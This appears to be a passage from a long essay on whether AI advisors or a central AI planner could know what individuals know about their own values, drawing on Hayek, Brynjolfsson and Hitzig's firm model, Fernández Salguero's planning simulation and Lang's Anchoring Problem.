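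The thresholds for λ in a chain of 100 cafés are:

| Cafés the headquarters can process (*K*) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI raises *K* starts from how little information people can take in. By one estimate, conscious human reasoning processes about 60 bits per second. When the paper was written, AI models could already take in between a few hundred and a couple of thousand pages at once and look up more when needed.

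The formula also assumes that coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort by the same λ whether the headquarters coordinates two cafés or a hundred. The paper calls this symmetry assumption quite strong. The table therefore shows which way the threshold moves and roughly how fast, but it does not predict when real firms will centralise.

### Retail chains and other early evidence

The evidence in the paper comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a computer system that told each store when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields described the store manager's job as "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and from 1991 its software wrote each store's restocking orders. Buyers at the head office decided what every store would carry.

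Over the same decades American retailing became more concentrated. The four largest firms' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. The share of spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite Brynjolfsson's earlier research with others, which found that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

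These trends fit the model but don't test it. Most predate modern AI, and a big chain can beat small shops through buying power or cheap credit. Market concentration is also weak evidence of who makes decisions inside a firm, since a large company may leave many of them to its branches. Mrs. Fields is better evidence, because the choice of what to bake did move from the shop to the centre. But a central system may spread because it is cheap to run and easy to supervise, even if the managers it replaced had better judgement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. In one trial they mention, a language model ran a small online shop, made some absurdly bad decisions and failed to make a profit.

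They also discuss forces that could keep decisions dispersed. Some skills are hard to record, and AI may cope badly with rare cases or people with unusual tastes. They call preferences a form of knowledge that machines may never learn perfectly, but add that this objection conflicts with the premise of the book they were writing for, which was about AI able to do all the cognitive work people do. Distance also matters, since a rover on Mars cannot wait minutes for instructions. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licensing could all limit centralisation. People may also want a human judge, coach or therapist because some decisions carry meaning, as many value questions do.

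### When knowledge flows outward

The paper emphasises how AI can move knowledge to the centre, but a personal AI advisor moves it from the centre to individuals. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the paper by the economist Avi Goldfarb, points out that headquarters have tacit knowledge too. In a franchise, the head office understands marketing and supply chains, while a manual already sets out many of the local decisions. If AI can carry knowledge to the centre, it can also carry the centre's knowledge to a restaurant owner, who could then forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb adds that AI may let one person do what used to take a department, and that it may spread quickly. By late 2024, 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI.

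Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede part of this, writing that dispersed ownership could become workable where it had not been before if the headquarters' own knowledge became transferable. They still expect centralisation where coordination is valuable and local autonomy is low.

An advisor that made managers more capable on their own would raise α in the model. In the table, if the headquarters can process all 100 cafés, raising α from 0.2 to its maximum of 1 raises the threshold from 1.2 to 2.0. Increasing the number of cafés the headquarters can process from ten to 100 lowers the threshold tenfold. So if AI strengthens both the managers and the headquarters, and coordination is worth a lot, central decisions do better in the model. If coordination is worth little, even a modest rise in α can keep the condition from being met.

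Goldfarb's optimism depends on access to AI models. If several companies offer competing models, or if anyone can run an open one, model makers will find it harder to gather power through their platforms. A restaurant owner whose advisor comes from the only supplier is more like a franchisee than an independent owner. Goldfarb also warns that dispersed AI could worsen polarisation and let more people carry out cyberattacks, and has doubts about drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of the firm. The same doubts apply to using that model to draw conclusions about the daughter and her father.

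### What a chatbot adds to what a person knows

Goldfarb has no formal model of how advice combines with a person's own knowledge, but the economist Tom Cunningham offers one in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025), a note that is unfinished in places. He treats a chatbot as an easy way to get answers that are already public. In the simplest version, people consult it when it can answer a question they cannot, so a doctor will ask it about law.

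In the fuller version, a question is a list of features, each with an unknown weight, and the true answer is the weighted sum of the features. People and the chatbot learn about the weights from different sets of answered questions. Someone's expected error on a new question depends on how far that question lies from the ones they have seen before. Consulting the chatbot helps only if it knows some of what the person does not.

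A simplified version of the daughter's decision illustrates this. Suppose it has three features: her father's temperament, the course of his illness and what a child owes a parent. Each adds 1 to the expected squared error until somebody learns its weight, so with no knowledge the error is 3. The daughter knows her father, so her error is 2. The chatbot has information about the illness, so consulting it reduces her error to 1. In Cunningham's model, consultation is worthwhile because each has information the other lacks. If she had no information that the chatbot lacked, letting it answer alone would take less effort.

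The remaining error comes from the value question. The chatbot may have read thousands of people's views about filial duty, but the model assumes that past answers were true and that one set of weights applies to everyone. If people differ in how much weight duty should carry, the chatbot can learn less about the daughter from other people's answers. The model still explains why a personal advisor might be better than a central AI or unaided reflection. Cunningham suggests that people use chatbots as advisors, and seldom let them act alone, because most questions have a large private component.

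He also works out what happens when everyone has a chatbot. If people earn more because they know more, chatbots narrow the differences between them. On average people consume more, the highest-paid earn less, and people trade less because they do for themselves what they used to pay for. Measured national income can therefore fall while people become better off. In moral advice, a priest or a wise aunt would lose the advantage of having read more than other people. An aunt who has known her niece since birth would keep the advantage of that knowledge, because it is not in any public record. Chatbots would thus remove the differences Hayek cared about least, since he was willing to grant that experts have better general knowledge.

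Less trade in advice may mean that people learn less from one another. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this risk in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. According to the summary in MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), people who look into a problem usually gain general knowledge as well as knowledge of their own case, and the general knowledge adds to what everyone can use. Good personalised advice gives them less reason to look into problems themselves. If they cut back their effort enough, and the advice is accurate enough, the economy can settle into a state where general knowledge has disappeared even though everyone still gets good advice. In this model, people are worse off with a very accurate advisor than with a moderately accurate one, but better ways of pooling what people have learned always help.

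This threatens the fifth premise, that many separate choices let people learn from one another. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's managers stop learning when they lose their cafés, but people with personal advisors could stop learning while keeping every right to decide. An advisor like Koralus's tutor, which asks questions and leaves the answers to the user, might avoid the problem if people were willing to use it. The model does not show whether moral understanding behaves like general knowledge in this way, but part of it probably does, since someone who has thought hard about caring for a parent can better help a friend in the same position.

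### No agreed measure of a good life

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model applies partly to value questions. The managers correspond to the people whose lives the decisions affect, and the headquarters corresponds to a central planner. Effort is the work of finding out what one values. The café stands for the right to make decisions about one's own life, and the information asset stands for what a person knows about herself. α is how well she would do without the planner, and λ is how much more her reflection would be worth if someone coordinated her decisions with other people's.

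For many value questions λ is probably close to 1. Two neighbours don't need to coordinate for one to become a monk and the other a banker. Other questions need more coordination, such as whether a town keeps its shops closed on Sundays, or how the daughter and her brother share the care of their father. When λ is exactly 1, the condition for central control fails whenever α is above 0. This does not prove that people should decide for themselves, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A planner whose research into moral questions helped everybody might still do better.

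The model does not apply to disagreements about values because it maximises total surplus, and every proposition compares that surplus under two arrangements. In a café chain the surplus is money, which the parties can count and share, and they all want more of it. People who disagree about values have no such quantity, because they disagree about what should go into the total. That disagreement is often the reason for asking who should decide.

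Suppose the daughter and her brother each score two arrangements on their own scale. If they decide separately, she gives the result 10 and he gives it 3. If someone decides for both of them, she gives it 6 and he gives it 8. If their points count equally, the central decision wins by 14 to 13. If hers count double, separate decisions win by 23 to 20. In a firm, the siblings would settle this with money, and the winner could compensate the loser. Here somebody has to choose how much her points count relative to his, and that choice is itself a value question. Hayek argued that a planner would need an ethical code that settles such questions, and that nobody has such a code.

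The model also treats the measure as fixed from the start. The parties cannot foresee every circumstance, but they know what they are trying to produce. Someone who takes her father in for a month may want something different afterward, and the model cannot represent that change.

The point about incentives carries over better, because it does not require adding one person's good to another's. The daughter has less reason to work out what she thinks she owes her father if an agency will decide who looks after him, just as a manager who does not own her café has less reason to study the neighbourhood. This favours leaving decisions to individuals even if a planner could learn everything they know today, since they might learn less once the planner decides. The effect is a matter of degree, though, because people also think about decisions they do not control, and those who expect to argue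 with a planner may think quite hard.

### A simulated planner against simulated markets

A simulation can score each outcome by many different sets of values instead of a single fixed measure. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) does this for a planner and two kinds of market. The simulated economies have 150 industries, ten regions, seven groups of people with different needs, and 140 firms. Industries use one another's output, so a planner who wants more bread must also order the flour and electricity needed to make it.

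The planner sees demand with some error, corrects it with local information, and works out how much each industry must produce to supply both consumers and the other industries. It gives priority to essential goods. Fernández Salguero calls the first market agentic because it simulates individual firms. Each firm belongs to one industry and supplies more when it expects a higher margin. Over ten rounds, prices rise where demand exceeds supply and fall where it does not. The second market, the meta-market, has smoother prices and larger reserves against shocks.

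Each economy belongs to one of five types: ordinary conditions, unusually high demand in some industries, tight capacity, a fragile production network, or a fuel and transport crisis. The simulation adds problems from ten sources, including noisy data, cyberattacks, corruption and changing preferences. It measures eleven kinds of loss, among them shortages of essential goods, inequality, rights violations, pollution and administrative cost. It combines these losses into scores using 25 randomly drawn sets of weights, and lower scores are better.

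The planner won by a wide margin. These are the results that Fernández Salguero reports:

| | Planner | Agentic market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, 10 training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Mean loss, 5 held-out economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Mean loss, 100 extra economies | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.287 |
| Unmet essential demand, fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner beat the meta-market in both the training and the held-out economies under every set of weights. A search for conditions that would reverse this result found none, but it ran for only 18 steps in each type of economy. The search came closest when capacity was tight, where the planner's loss reached 96% of the meta-market's under one set of weights.

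Fernández Salguero then audits the simulation and finds that much of the planner's lead comes from the simulation's design. The planner uses the production network, while firms make goods without buying inputs from other industries. The program assigns the 140 firms to the 150 industries at random, which left 61 industries (41%) without a firm in one typical economy, and new firms cannot enter. The planner's rule of serving essential needs first matches one of the scores directly, and the markets have no comparable rule. The program sets the planner's violations of rights to zero in advance. Four of the five held-out types of economy also appeared in training.

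The simulated planner has most of the knowledge that Hayek thought no planner could have. Its estimates of demand are off by about 3% on average, its local correction comes from averaging the regional information that is supposed to be hidden, and it knows every industry's capacity and production needs exactly. The simulation therefore confirms that a planner with this knowledge does well, which Hayek had already granted in 1945. Although "polycentric" is in the title, the simulation does not test polycentric planning, in which several partly independent centres share authority, because its regions make no decisions of their own.

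Varying the weights captures only disagreement over how much inequality or pollution matters. The simulated judges all count both as losses, but people may disagree about whether something is a loss at all. A weighted sum also lets enough extra output make up for violated rights. Fernández Salguero suggests treating rights as limits that no outcome may cross. Many people would accept such limits in principle but disagree about which rights to include.

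One part of the program more closely resembles a planner who consults people about their values. It compares a case in which all the simulated people report their needs truthfully with one in which they all exaggerate by 15% to 140%. An auditor compares each report with a separate, imperfect signal of the person's need and penalises large gaps. On average, people ended up worse off when they exaggerated, though this mostly reflects the heavy penalty. An auditor can at least look at someone's household to check their needs. If the daughter told a planner that her career mattered more to her than anything else, the planner would have no independent record to check her claim against.

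Fernández Salguero distinguishes four levels of evidence that a simulation can supply. The first requires the program to solve its own equations correctly, and the second requires the comparison between institutions to be fair within the simulated world. The third requires the simulated world to match real-world data, and the fourth requires the conclusions to survive real politics and law and people who adapt to the system. Fernández Salguero judges that the paper's own simulation does well at the first level, partly reaches the second and gets no further. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's propositions, by contrast, rest on exact algebra, but the evidence that real firms follow it is indirect, and there is no evidence for extending it to values.

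A common objection to central planning is that it requires too much computation. *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?*, written by the economist Valentin Boboc for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, cites an estimate that a leading supercomputer would take about 10.5 quintillion years to allocate 80,000 goods among six billion consumers. Fernández Salguero, whose program solves a network of 2,600 industries in under a hundredth of a second, concludes that computation is not the main obstacle. His program solves a different problem, however, because it assumes fixed production recipes for each industry and leaves out the choices of individual consumers. Estimates of the difficulty therefore depend on how much detail the planner is supposed to settle. Boboc's stronger objection is Hayek's, that markets help to create the data a planner would need.

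That objection applies to simulations too. Fernández Salguero's program counts changing preferences among its ten kinds of trouble, so it treats a change of mind as noise that makes demand harder to meet. In a simulation of AI-assisted reflection, changes of mind would be the main thing to study. The modeller would need a rule for how experience and conversation alter what people value, and a way to score the values they end up with. Scoring them would require answering the value questions before the simulation began. Without a score, the modeller could still measure some things, such as how often people later reject a decision they made on an advisor's suggestion, or how many different ways of life remain when everyone consults the same model.

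## Whether a superhuman AI could know what individuals know about their own values

Fernández Salguero's simulated planner did well because the program gave it most of the knowledge it needed. A superhuman AI, one that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work, might gather that knowledge itself. If it could also learn what people know about their own values, the argument's second premise would be false, and the case for leaving value questions to individuals would need other support.

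### The case that AI removes the knowledge problem

Planners placed this hope in computers long before modern AI. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, who balked at the cost. Lange later described the market as an outdated computing device and said an electronic computer could solve its equations in under a second. Both men were thinking about calculation, but a faster computer doesn't help a planner who lacks the data.

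The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, as arguing that AI "can embody the preferences and knowledge of many or even all humans". To see how this might work for values, suppose a central AI took on the daughter's decision about her father. Hayek's planner had only statistics, but this AI could talk for hours with her and with everyone else, and follow up on any unexpected answer. It could also infer things she cannot say. If she had turned down five live-in carers without being able to explain why, it might identify what the five had in common. Having followed thousands of people through similar decisions, it could predict what she would endorse after long thought, and it could revise its advice the day her father had a fall.

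Such an AI could give different people different answers, so Hayek's complaint that planners lump different cases together would not apply to it. It might even know the daughter better than she knows herself, since people often misjudge how they will feel about a decision a year later. The argument's third premise, that whoever holds the relevant knowledge should decide, would then support letting the AI decide.

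Hayek's defenders have several replies. Some would hold against any AI, however capable, while others describe the limits of the systems that exist now.

### Tacit knowledge

In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines, citing Hayek, wrote that central planning fails because productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, not because planners lack intelligence, and that an AI trying to collect such knowledge would meet the same difficulty. DBx (2026), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, took the remark from a Wall Street Journal report and added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could.

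The Cosmos Institute gives the example of a bank manager who meets a local business owner about a loan and senses that something is wrong. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and small differences from earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues. The institute concedes that a machine might learn to detect them. Polanyi thought that no amount of theory about the motorcar could replace a driver's skill, yet cars now drive themselves. But the institute thinks driving is mostly seeing and moving, whereas the manager uses years of experience to interpret another person, which more processing power would not enable a machine to do.

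The argument that an AI could never know all that individuals know about their own values is that somebody decides what data to record. A file on a meeting, for example, may include the transcript but leave out the handshake. This is a good objection to a dataset compiled in advance, but it is weaker against an AI that talks with one person for years and chooses its own questions. The institute answers that such an AI still could not tell when its categories had stopped fitting, because its measure of what matters comes from a framework that someone gave it. But people also get their first categories from parents and language, and some outgrow them. The institute doesn't show that a machine never could. Its other evidence, that AI plays chess superbly but falters in social reasoning games, describes systems at one point in time.

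Tacit knowledge is therefore an obstacle for present systems, but probably not for every possible one. The institute also points out that the manager has something to lose if she is wrong. This gives her a motive to be careful, which is a good reason to let her decide, but a planner could know everything she knows without sharing that motive.

### Noticing a chance to use what one knows

The economist Israel Kirzner tells a story about a mother who cannot soothe her teething child. A travelling salesman sells her a colourful toy for five dollars, and the child calms down. She then sees that the toy is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have put together in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but never thought of acting on them. In Kirzner's terms, she had information-knowledge but lacked action-knowledge. The Cosmos Institute concludes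 that an AI could collect every fact in the economy and still miss opportunities, because an entrepreneur's alertness is not a matter of drawing conclusions from known data.

The story applies to value questions, since people who know everything about their families can still overlook an obvious arrangement. But it does little to support the case for individuals deciding for themselves. The mother had the local knowledge and missed the chance, and the idea came from someone who had never seen her kitchen. An advisor that knew what was in her cupboards might well have suggested the marbles. Much of the failure came from a lack of attention, and machines have plenty of attention, so Kirzner's reply gives no reason to think that every AI must fail.

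One reason to have many people looking is that people with different histories notice different things. A single AI that asked everyone the same kind of question might miss the same thing in every family.

### Knowledge that does not exist until someone acts

In 1979 Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman over the objections of the rest of his company. Consumer surveys had consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that could not record. The Cosmos Institute argues that even far richer surveys could not have led anyone to the Walkman, since people came to want one partly because it existed. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* likewise argues that the data planners want do not exist unless people buy and sell the means of production in free markets.

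However, people can predict things that do not exist yet, such as tomorrow's weather. Morita predicted the demand for the Walkman after seeing people carry large stereos to the beach and play music in their cars, and an AI that had seen the same might have made the same guess. Entrepreneurs also guess wrong, as Sony did with its Betamax video recorder, which lost its market to VHS. In both cases, only sales showed who was right. Whether the reply holds in principle depends on whether anyone could predict well enough to do without the trial.

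A superhuman AI might be able to predict how one person would respond to a familiar way of life. Many people have spent a month caring for a parent, and an AI that knew their stories and the daughter's could make a good guess at how her month would go. Predicting how a whole society's values will change is much harder, because each person's response depends on other people's, and small accidents determine who imitates whom. The central AI would also have to predict the influence of people's own AI advisors. Working all this out in detail might take as much computation as the process itself. So the discovery argument may hold against any AI when many people influence one another over a long time, but it holds only against present systems when one person is considering a well-known kind of life.

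The Cosmos Institute grants that someone may one day build a system that predicts the results of exchange without the exchange taking place, but it puts the burden of proof on those who expect this. Its case rests partly on risk, since a society that dismantles its price system cannot easily reverse the decision, whereas an entrepreneur who bets wrong loses his own capital. It would be similarly hard to reverse a society's decision to stop letting people work out their own values and rely instead on predictions of what they would have concluded.

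### Values that people form by choosing

Ruth Chang's paper *Hard Choices* (2017), the source of Koralus's remark about discovering values by deciding, offers a stronger reply than that remark suggests. Lang (2025) gives a fuller account in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, a philosophy paper on personal AI advisors. Chang holds that some options are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better, and more facts would not settle the matter. Suppose the daughter sees caring for her father and staying in surgery this way. The two are not exactly equal, because a small improvement to one, such as an extra week's holiday at the hospital, would not make it the better choice. On Chang's account, she then has to commit herself to one, and her commitment gives her the reason to prefer it.

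Before she commits, there is no correct answer for an AI to know. Even if an AI confidently predicted that she would choose her father, she would make no mistake by choosing surgery. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects to personalised AI on similar grounds, because it "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang thinks this objection works only against an advisor that tells people what they should want or do, not one that reasons with them and lets them decide. The objection would apply to a planner that acted on its predictions.

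If Chang is right, this limit applies in principle to any AI. But some philosophers think that one of the two options is better and people cannot tell which. If they are right, a superhuman AI might be able to tell. The reply also covers only some value questions. It does not cover whether the daughter may leave her father where the staff neglect him, because those options are not on a par.

Even if the reply succeeds and caring and surgery really are on a par, a planner that assigned her to one of them would not have chosen the worse option. The arrangement would lack her commitment, which is an act only she can perform rather than knowledge only she has.

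A post on the blog Knowledge Problem describes a more ordinary way that choosing shapes preferences. People often cannot state their goals in advance. They learn by observing outcomes, then revise their preferences, their instructions and how far they trust the agent acting for them. An AI could act for someone in this way without knowing their final preferences at the start. A central AI could do so as well as a personal advisor could, if it let people change their minds. The daughter's position would then depend mainly on whether she could take the decision back.

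### Honest reports and the effects of being watched

In Fernández Salguero's simulation, people could exaggerate their needs to the planner. The daughter might likewise overstate her devotion to surgery so that a planner sends her father to live with her brother. She has less reason to mislead her own advisor, which uses the truth only to help her, and this is an advantage of dispersed reflection. A superhuman AI could compare what people report with what they do, but people who knew this could stage their behaviour as well. The AI might detect that too, so misreporting makes a planner's task harder but not impossible.

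Formal economics bears on how much people would have to report. Truth on the Market's *How Much Information Do Markets Require?* (2023) points to results from the 1970s and 1980s that grew out of the work of the economist Leonid Hurwicz. They count the messages that an economy needs to reach an efficient allocation, one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. With *N* people and *L* goods, competitive trade can do this with

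*N*(*L* − 1)

numbers. These are the prices of all goods but one, and the trades of all people but one in those goods. Three people trading five goods need twelve numbers, four of them prices and eight of them trades. Under standard assumptions, no other reliable method needs fewer. Faster computers make no difference to this, because the result counts messages and not calculations.

The result shows that markets need little communication, but it doesn't show that planners must fail. For an AI that learned people's preferences from conversations they were having anyway, long messages would be little burden. The theorem also assumes that people know what they want and that their choices don't harm bystanders. Nobody has proved a counterpart for values, which have no prices.

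Finally, watching people may change them. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very powerful AI, questions whether an AI could model a person extremely accurately from outside. It might have to inspect the person's brain, and the measuring might make people less productive. The Cosmos Institute argues more generally that people's expectations and ways of interpreting things shift when a planner observes them and intervenes. In principle, a good predictor can allow for such reactions. It could also disturb people less by watching in secret, but most of them would reject this surveillance if they knew about it.

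The disturbance is harder to avoid with values. An AI that asks the daughter whether she resents her father may cause her to resent him. Lang describes a related danger, the interference problem, in which a user who believes that the AI sees more than she does may accept a false description of herself and then come to fit it. No AI could lead a person through serious reflection without changing her, so none could get a perfectly neutral reading of her values. This limit holds in principle, but it counts against a personal advisor as much as against a planner.

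### The dilemma of the capable advisor

Proponents of AI-assisted reflection rely on advisors that know their users well. An advisor that knows little about the daughter can give her only general advice she could get from a book, but one that knows her well has acquired the knowledge that, according to the argument, nobody can fully pass on. The fourth premise, that an advisor helps without taking over, then undermines the second. And if the advisor's provider can read what it has learned, the provider may hold much of the knowledge a planner would need.

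Lang describes a personalised advisor that would learn about its user from interviews and questionnaires, and possibly from social media, searches, purchases and wearable sensors. It would use this information to build one model of the user as she is now and another of the person she would like to be. These models would also be very useful to a government that wanted to answer value questions for a whole population. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* describes both a benefit and a danger of such knowledge. An agent that knows a man is buying a textbook because he is retraining for a new profession may find him a course, a mentor or a first client. But the same agents could organise human life "on a scale beyond the wildest dream of the Soviet planner".

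The economist Daron Acemoglu, who later co-wrote the model in which accurate advice erodes general knowledge, saw companies as a source of this danger. His 2023 Project Syndicate article, *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, also discusses the challenge to Hayek from those who hope AI could do the planner's calculations. Acemoglu finds this challenge superficial and argues that even if AI could do them, power in the hands of one authority would be dangerous. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, when Stalin had sufficient information and used it to take as much grain as possible. Hayek also cared about how information comes into being, and Acemoglu doubts that even a very powerful language model could handle knowledge that cannot enter into statistics.

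Acemoglu thinks the second challenge goes deeper. Hayek expected markets to keep the use of information dispersed, but the large companies building AI are in the business of centralising it. Much of humanity could easily end up getting its information from one model. Acemoglu still wants decentralisation and concludes that protecting it may now require regulation, which Hayek's admirers usually oppose. He was writing about information in general, but his point is more pressing for personal advisors, because people tell them things they would not type into a search engine.

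A society that resisted planners in the past might not resist AI advisors. Luke Drago argues that centralisation through AI is easier to fight than many believe, because people have always opposed attempts to make them legible to a central authority, and hidden knowledge is hard to capture. But those people were usually facing a census-taker or an inspector, who offered them little in return, whereas the daughter talks to her advisor because it helps her.

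A person could partly avoid this dilemma by keeping the knowledge on a device she owns. Her advisor would know a great deal about her, but no company or ministry would, so the knowledge would stay dispersed even though it could be transferred. However, a device may be too small to run the most capable models, so she might have to choose between good advice and private advice. Its supplier can also change the software with an update, and a court can order her to unlock it. A government might not even need the files, because it could ask every advisor to summarise its user's preferences. Some users would welcome that as an easy way to have a say, but each summary would give a central planner some of this knowledge.

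Confidentiality is another protection. Doctors, lawyers and priests have long had legal and professional duties to keep their clients' secrets, and similar duties could bind the providers of advisors. The comparison is imperfect, because a priest knows the secrets of one parish, while a provider could quickly search those of a hundred million people. Storing less data is a further protection. An advisor like Koralus's philosophy tutor, which mainly asks questions, can be useful without a detailed file on the user, although it will then miss contradictions between what she says now and what she said months ago.

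These measures are meant to stop anyone from gathering the knowledge, but they don't show that nobody could, so they need a justification of their own. If the knowledge does reach a centre, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model implies that central control can be worthwhile where coordination is valuable enough. A right to decide about one's own life would hold even then. But Hayek's third premise cannot justify that right, because it assigns the decision to whoever has the knowledge, and by then the provider might have more of it than the daughter.

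### The Anchoring Problem

An advisor that serves one person still has to determine whose wishes to follow when that person changes. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor can "drop anchor", holding on to the values its user started with, and risk missing a real change of mind. Or it can "chase the horizon", adjusting to whatever she now says she values or wants to become, and risk endorsing every excuse. The definition of intent alignment doesn't settle the matter, because an AI that tries to do what its user wants must still choose between what she wants tonight and what she wanted to become a year ago.

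His example is a guest whose host offers her a meat dish. Her advisor models her present self as a lapsed vegetarian and her aspirational self as a strict one, and it advises her with the aim of narrowing the gap. She replies that she does not recognise herself in its description. The models may be wrong, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be denying it because meat tempts her. Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia. If she is honest and knows herself, "I have never believed that" suggests a faulty model and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but she would say the same things if she were deceiving herself.

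The hardest case is a person who gives up a moral theory because he finds it too demanding. He might ask an advisor for utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total welfare, and reject utilitarianism when the advisor tells him to give away most of his money. He may have discovered what he really believes, or he may have changed his beliefs to keep his money.

For such cases, Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who distinguishes conflicts that arise only because a person cannot do two things at once, such as hiking and going to a concert on the same day, from conflicts in which the desires themselves oppose each other. The vegetarian's better judgement gives no weight to the pleasure of eating meat, so she cannot weigh the two by deliberating. The outlook she endorses on reflection is dominant, and the other is subordinate but still moves her. Lang would have the advisor support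 the dominant outlook by default but keep it open to challenge, because the subordinate one may be the beginning of a better view. In Mark Twain's novel, for example, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong.

Lang's solution is co-reasoning, in which advisor and user give each other reasons. The advisor asks what has changed and what the user was feeling, and points out where her account conflicts with what she has said or done before. It expects a better explanation for a sudden, large change than for a small one that is easy to understand. If it still cannot tell what has happened, it leaves its models of her unchanged and waits, but it cannot veto what she does.

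Suppose the daughter told her advisor last year that she wanted to be someone who would look after her father herself. After two terrible weeks of doing so, she says she never owed him that. On Lang's account, a feeling of having betrayed herself would suggest akrasia (weakness of will), while a feeling of distance from her old aspiration would suggest a real change. He treats these feelings as evidence that can be outweighed, and he is right to be cautious. People who leave a duty that was crushing them often feel guilty for years, and Huck felt guilty too. A test that counts guilt as a sign of weakness favours old values over new ones. Oddly, it also requires the daughter to convince her own advisor that she has changed.

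An advisor needs a standard for deciding which changes in a user's values to accept. Lang argues that an advisor can be neutral on most moral theories but not on what counts as a genuine change of values. Users can't each set that standard for themselves, because a user who revised it would be revising the rule by which the advisor judges revisions. So developers must choose a theory of how people change, and a company's choice would apply to all its users. The system would then answer a value question centrally, which it was meant to avoid. Competing advisors with different theories would help, if users could find out what the theories were.

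The Anchoring Problem also affects the central AI in Mowshowitz's picture. To predict what the daughter would endorse after reflection, the AI must assume a starting point and a way of reflecting. If she began from last year's aspirations and talked mostly to former carers, she might reach a different conclusion than if she began from this month's exhaustion and talked to her colleagues. A superhuman AI could perhaps predict both results exactly, but it would still have to choose between them, and more information about her would not determine that choice.

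### What remains if AI knows more

Even if AI comes to know most of what people know about their own values, several reasons to leave decisions to individuals would remain, but they do not all support the same conclusion.

The first is experiment. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, the philosopher Will MacAskill argued against aiming directly at any particular utopia, because nobody knows enough about what the best future would be. He would rather bring society to what he calls viatopia, a condition from which it can steer itself towards something good. He compares this to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process that leaves room for experiment rather than an outcome. The argument holds as long as even a superhuman AI is ignorant of ways of life that nobody has tried. It doesn't automatically favour individuals, since a central planner could run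 many experiments too. But the planner would decide which experiments to start and when to stop them, and it would be tempted to stop those it judged wrong by its own moral theory.

Dispersed decisions also limit the damage from moral error. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral conception, even after reflection. He expects people with total power to do worse than average, partly because of the kind of person who tends to get it and partly because nobody around them will contradict them. An AI planner might escape the second problem if its makers trained it to look for criticism, but it would still depend on whoever controlled it. Dispersal protects against error only if people's errors differ, and experiments with shared models give reason to doubt that they will. MacAskill expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI advisors, whose discretion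 a handful of companies will determine. He wants these advisors to have some broad prosocial drives, so that they remind users of other people's interests without promoting one moral view. This departs from intent alignment, because such an advisor would raise the brother's interests even if the daughter did not want to hear about them.

Protection against abuse becomes more important as AI improves. A government that could predict what each citizen would put up with could take more from all of them, as Stalin did from the Ukrainian peasants with far cruder information. The same progress that weakens the argument from knowledge therefore strengthens Acemoglu's argument in Project Syndicate. His argument supports limits on who may hold the knowledge and act on it, but it doesn't show that individuals answer value questions well.

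Autonomy, which Koralus describes as ownership of one's judgements, is a reason to let the daughter decide even if an AI knew the right answer for certain and she were about to get it wrong. This argument does not depend on who knows more, so it cannot support the claim that individuals would answer value questions better than a planner. It also has to account for people who would rather not decide. Lang thinks nobody can coherently use a personal advisor, whose purpose is to serve the user's own outlook, to put herself under a dictatorial AI, and he compares this to Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery. If the daughter asks an AI to choose her father's nursing home, that is more like hiring a lawyer. A person who follows her advisor on everything, and could stop at any time but never does, falls between these cases, and people who care about autonomy may disagree about whether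 she still has it.

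## How market failures limit the comparison

Economists can prove that markets are efficient only under certain conditions. Each person's choices must affect others only through prices. There must be a market for everything people care about. Buyers must know the quality of what they buy, and no buyer or seller may be powerful enough to set the price. The proof also takes people's wants as given.

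Individual choices about values don't meet most of these conditions. The daughter's decision directly affects her father and brother, and nobody can buy or sell a sense of duty or the lessons of a life. Few people can tell good advice on values from bad, and a handful of companies may end up supplying that advice. People's wants aren't fixed either, since AI-assisted reflection is meant to let people revise them.

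Ordinary markets also fail to meet the conditions. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, cites a 1986 paper by the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz, who showed that externalities are the norm wherever information is imperfect and some markets are missing. Most economists still prefer markets to planning for most goods. An unmet condition is a reason to ask how much people lose as a result and whether a central planner would do better.

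### The limits Hayek accepted

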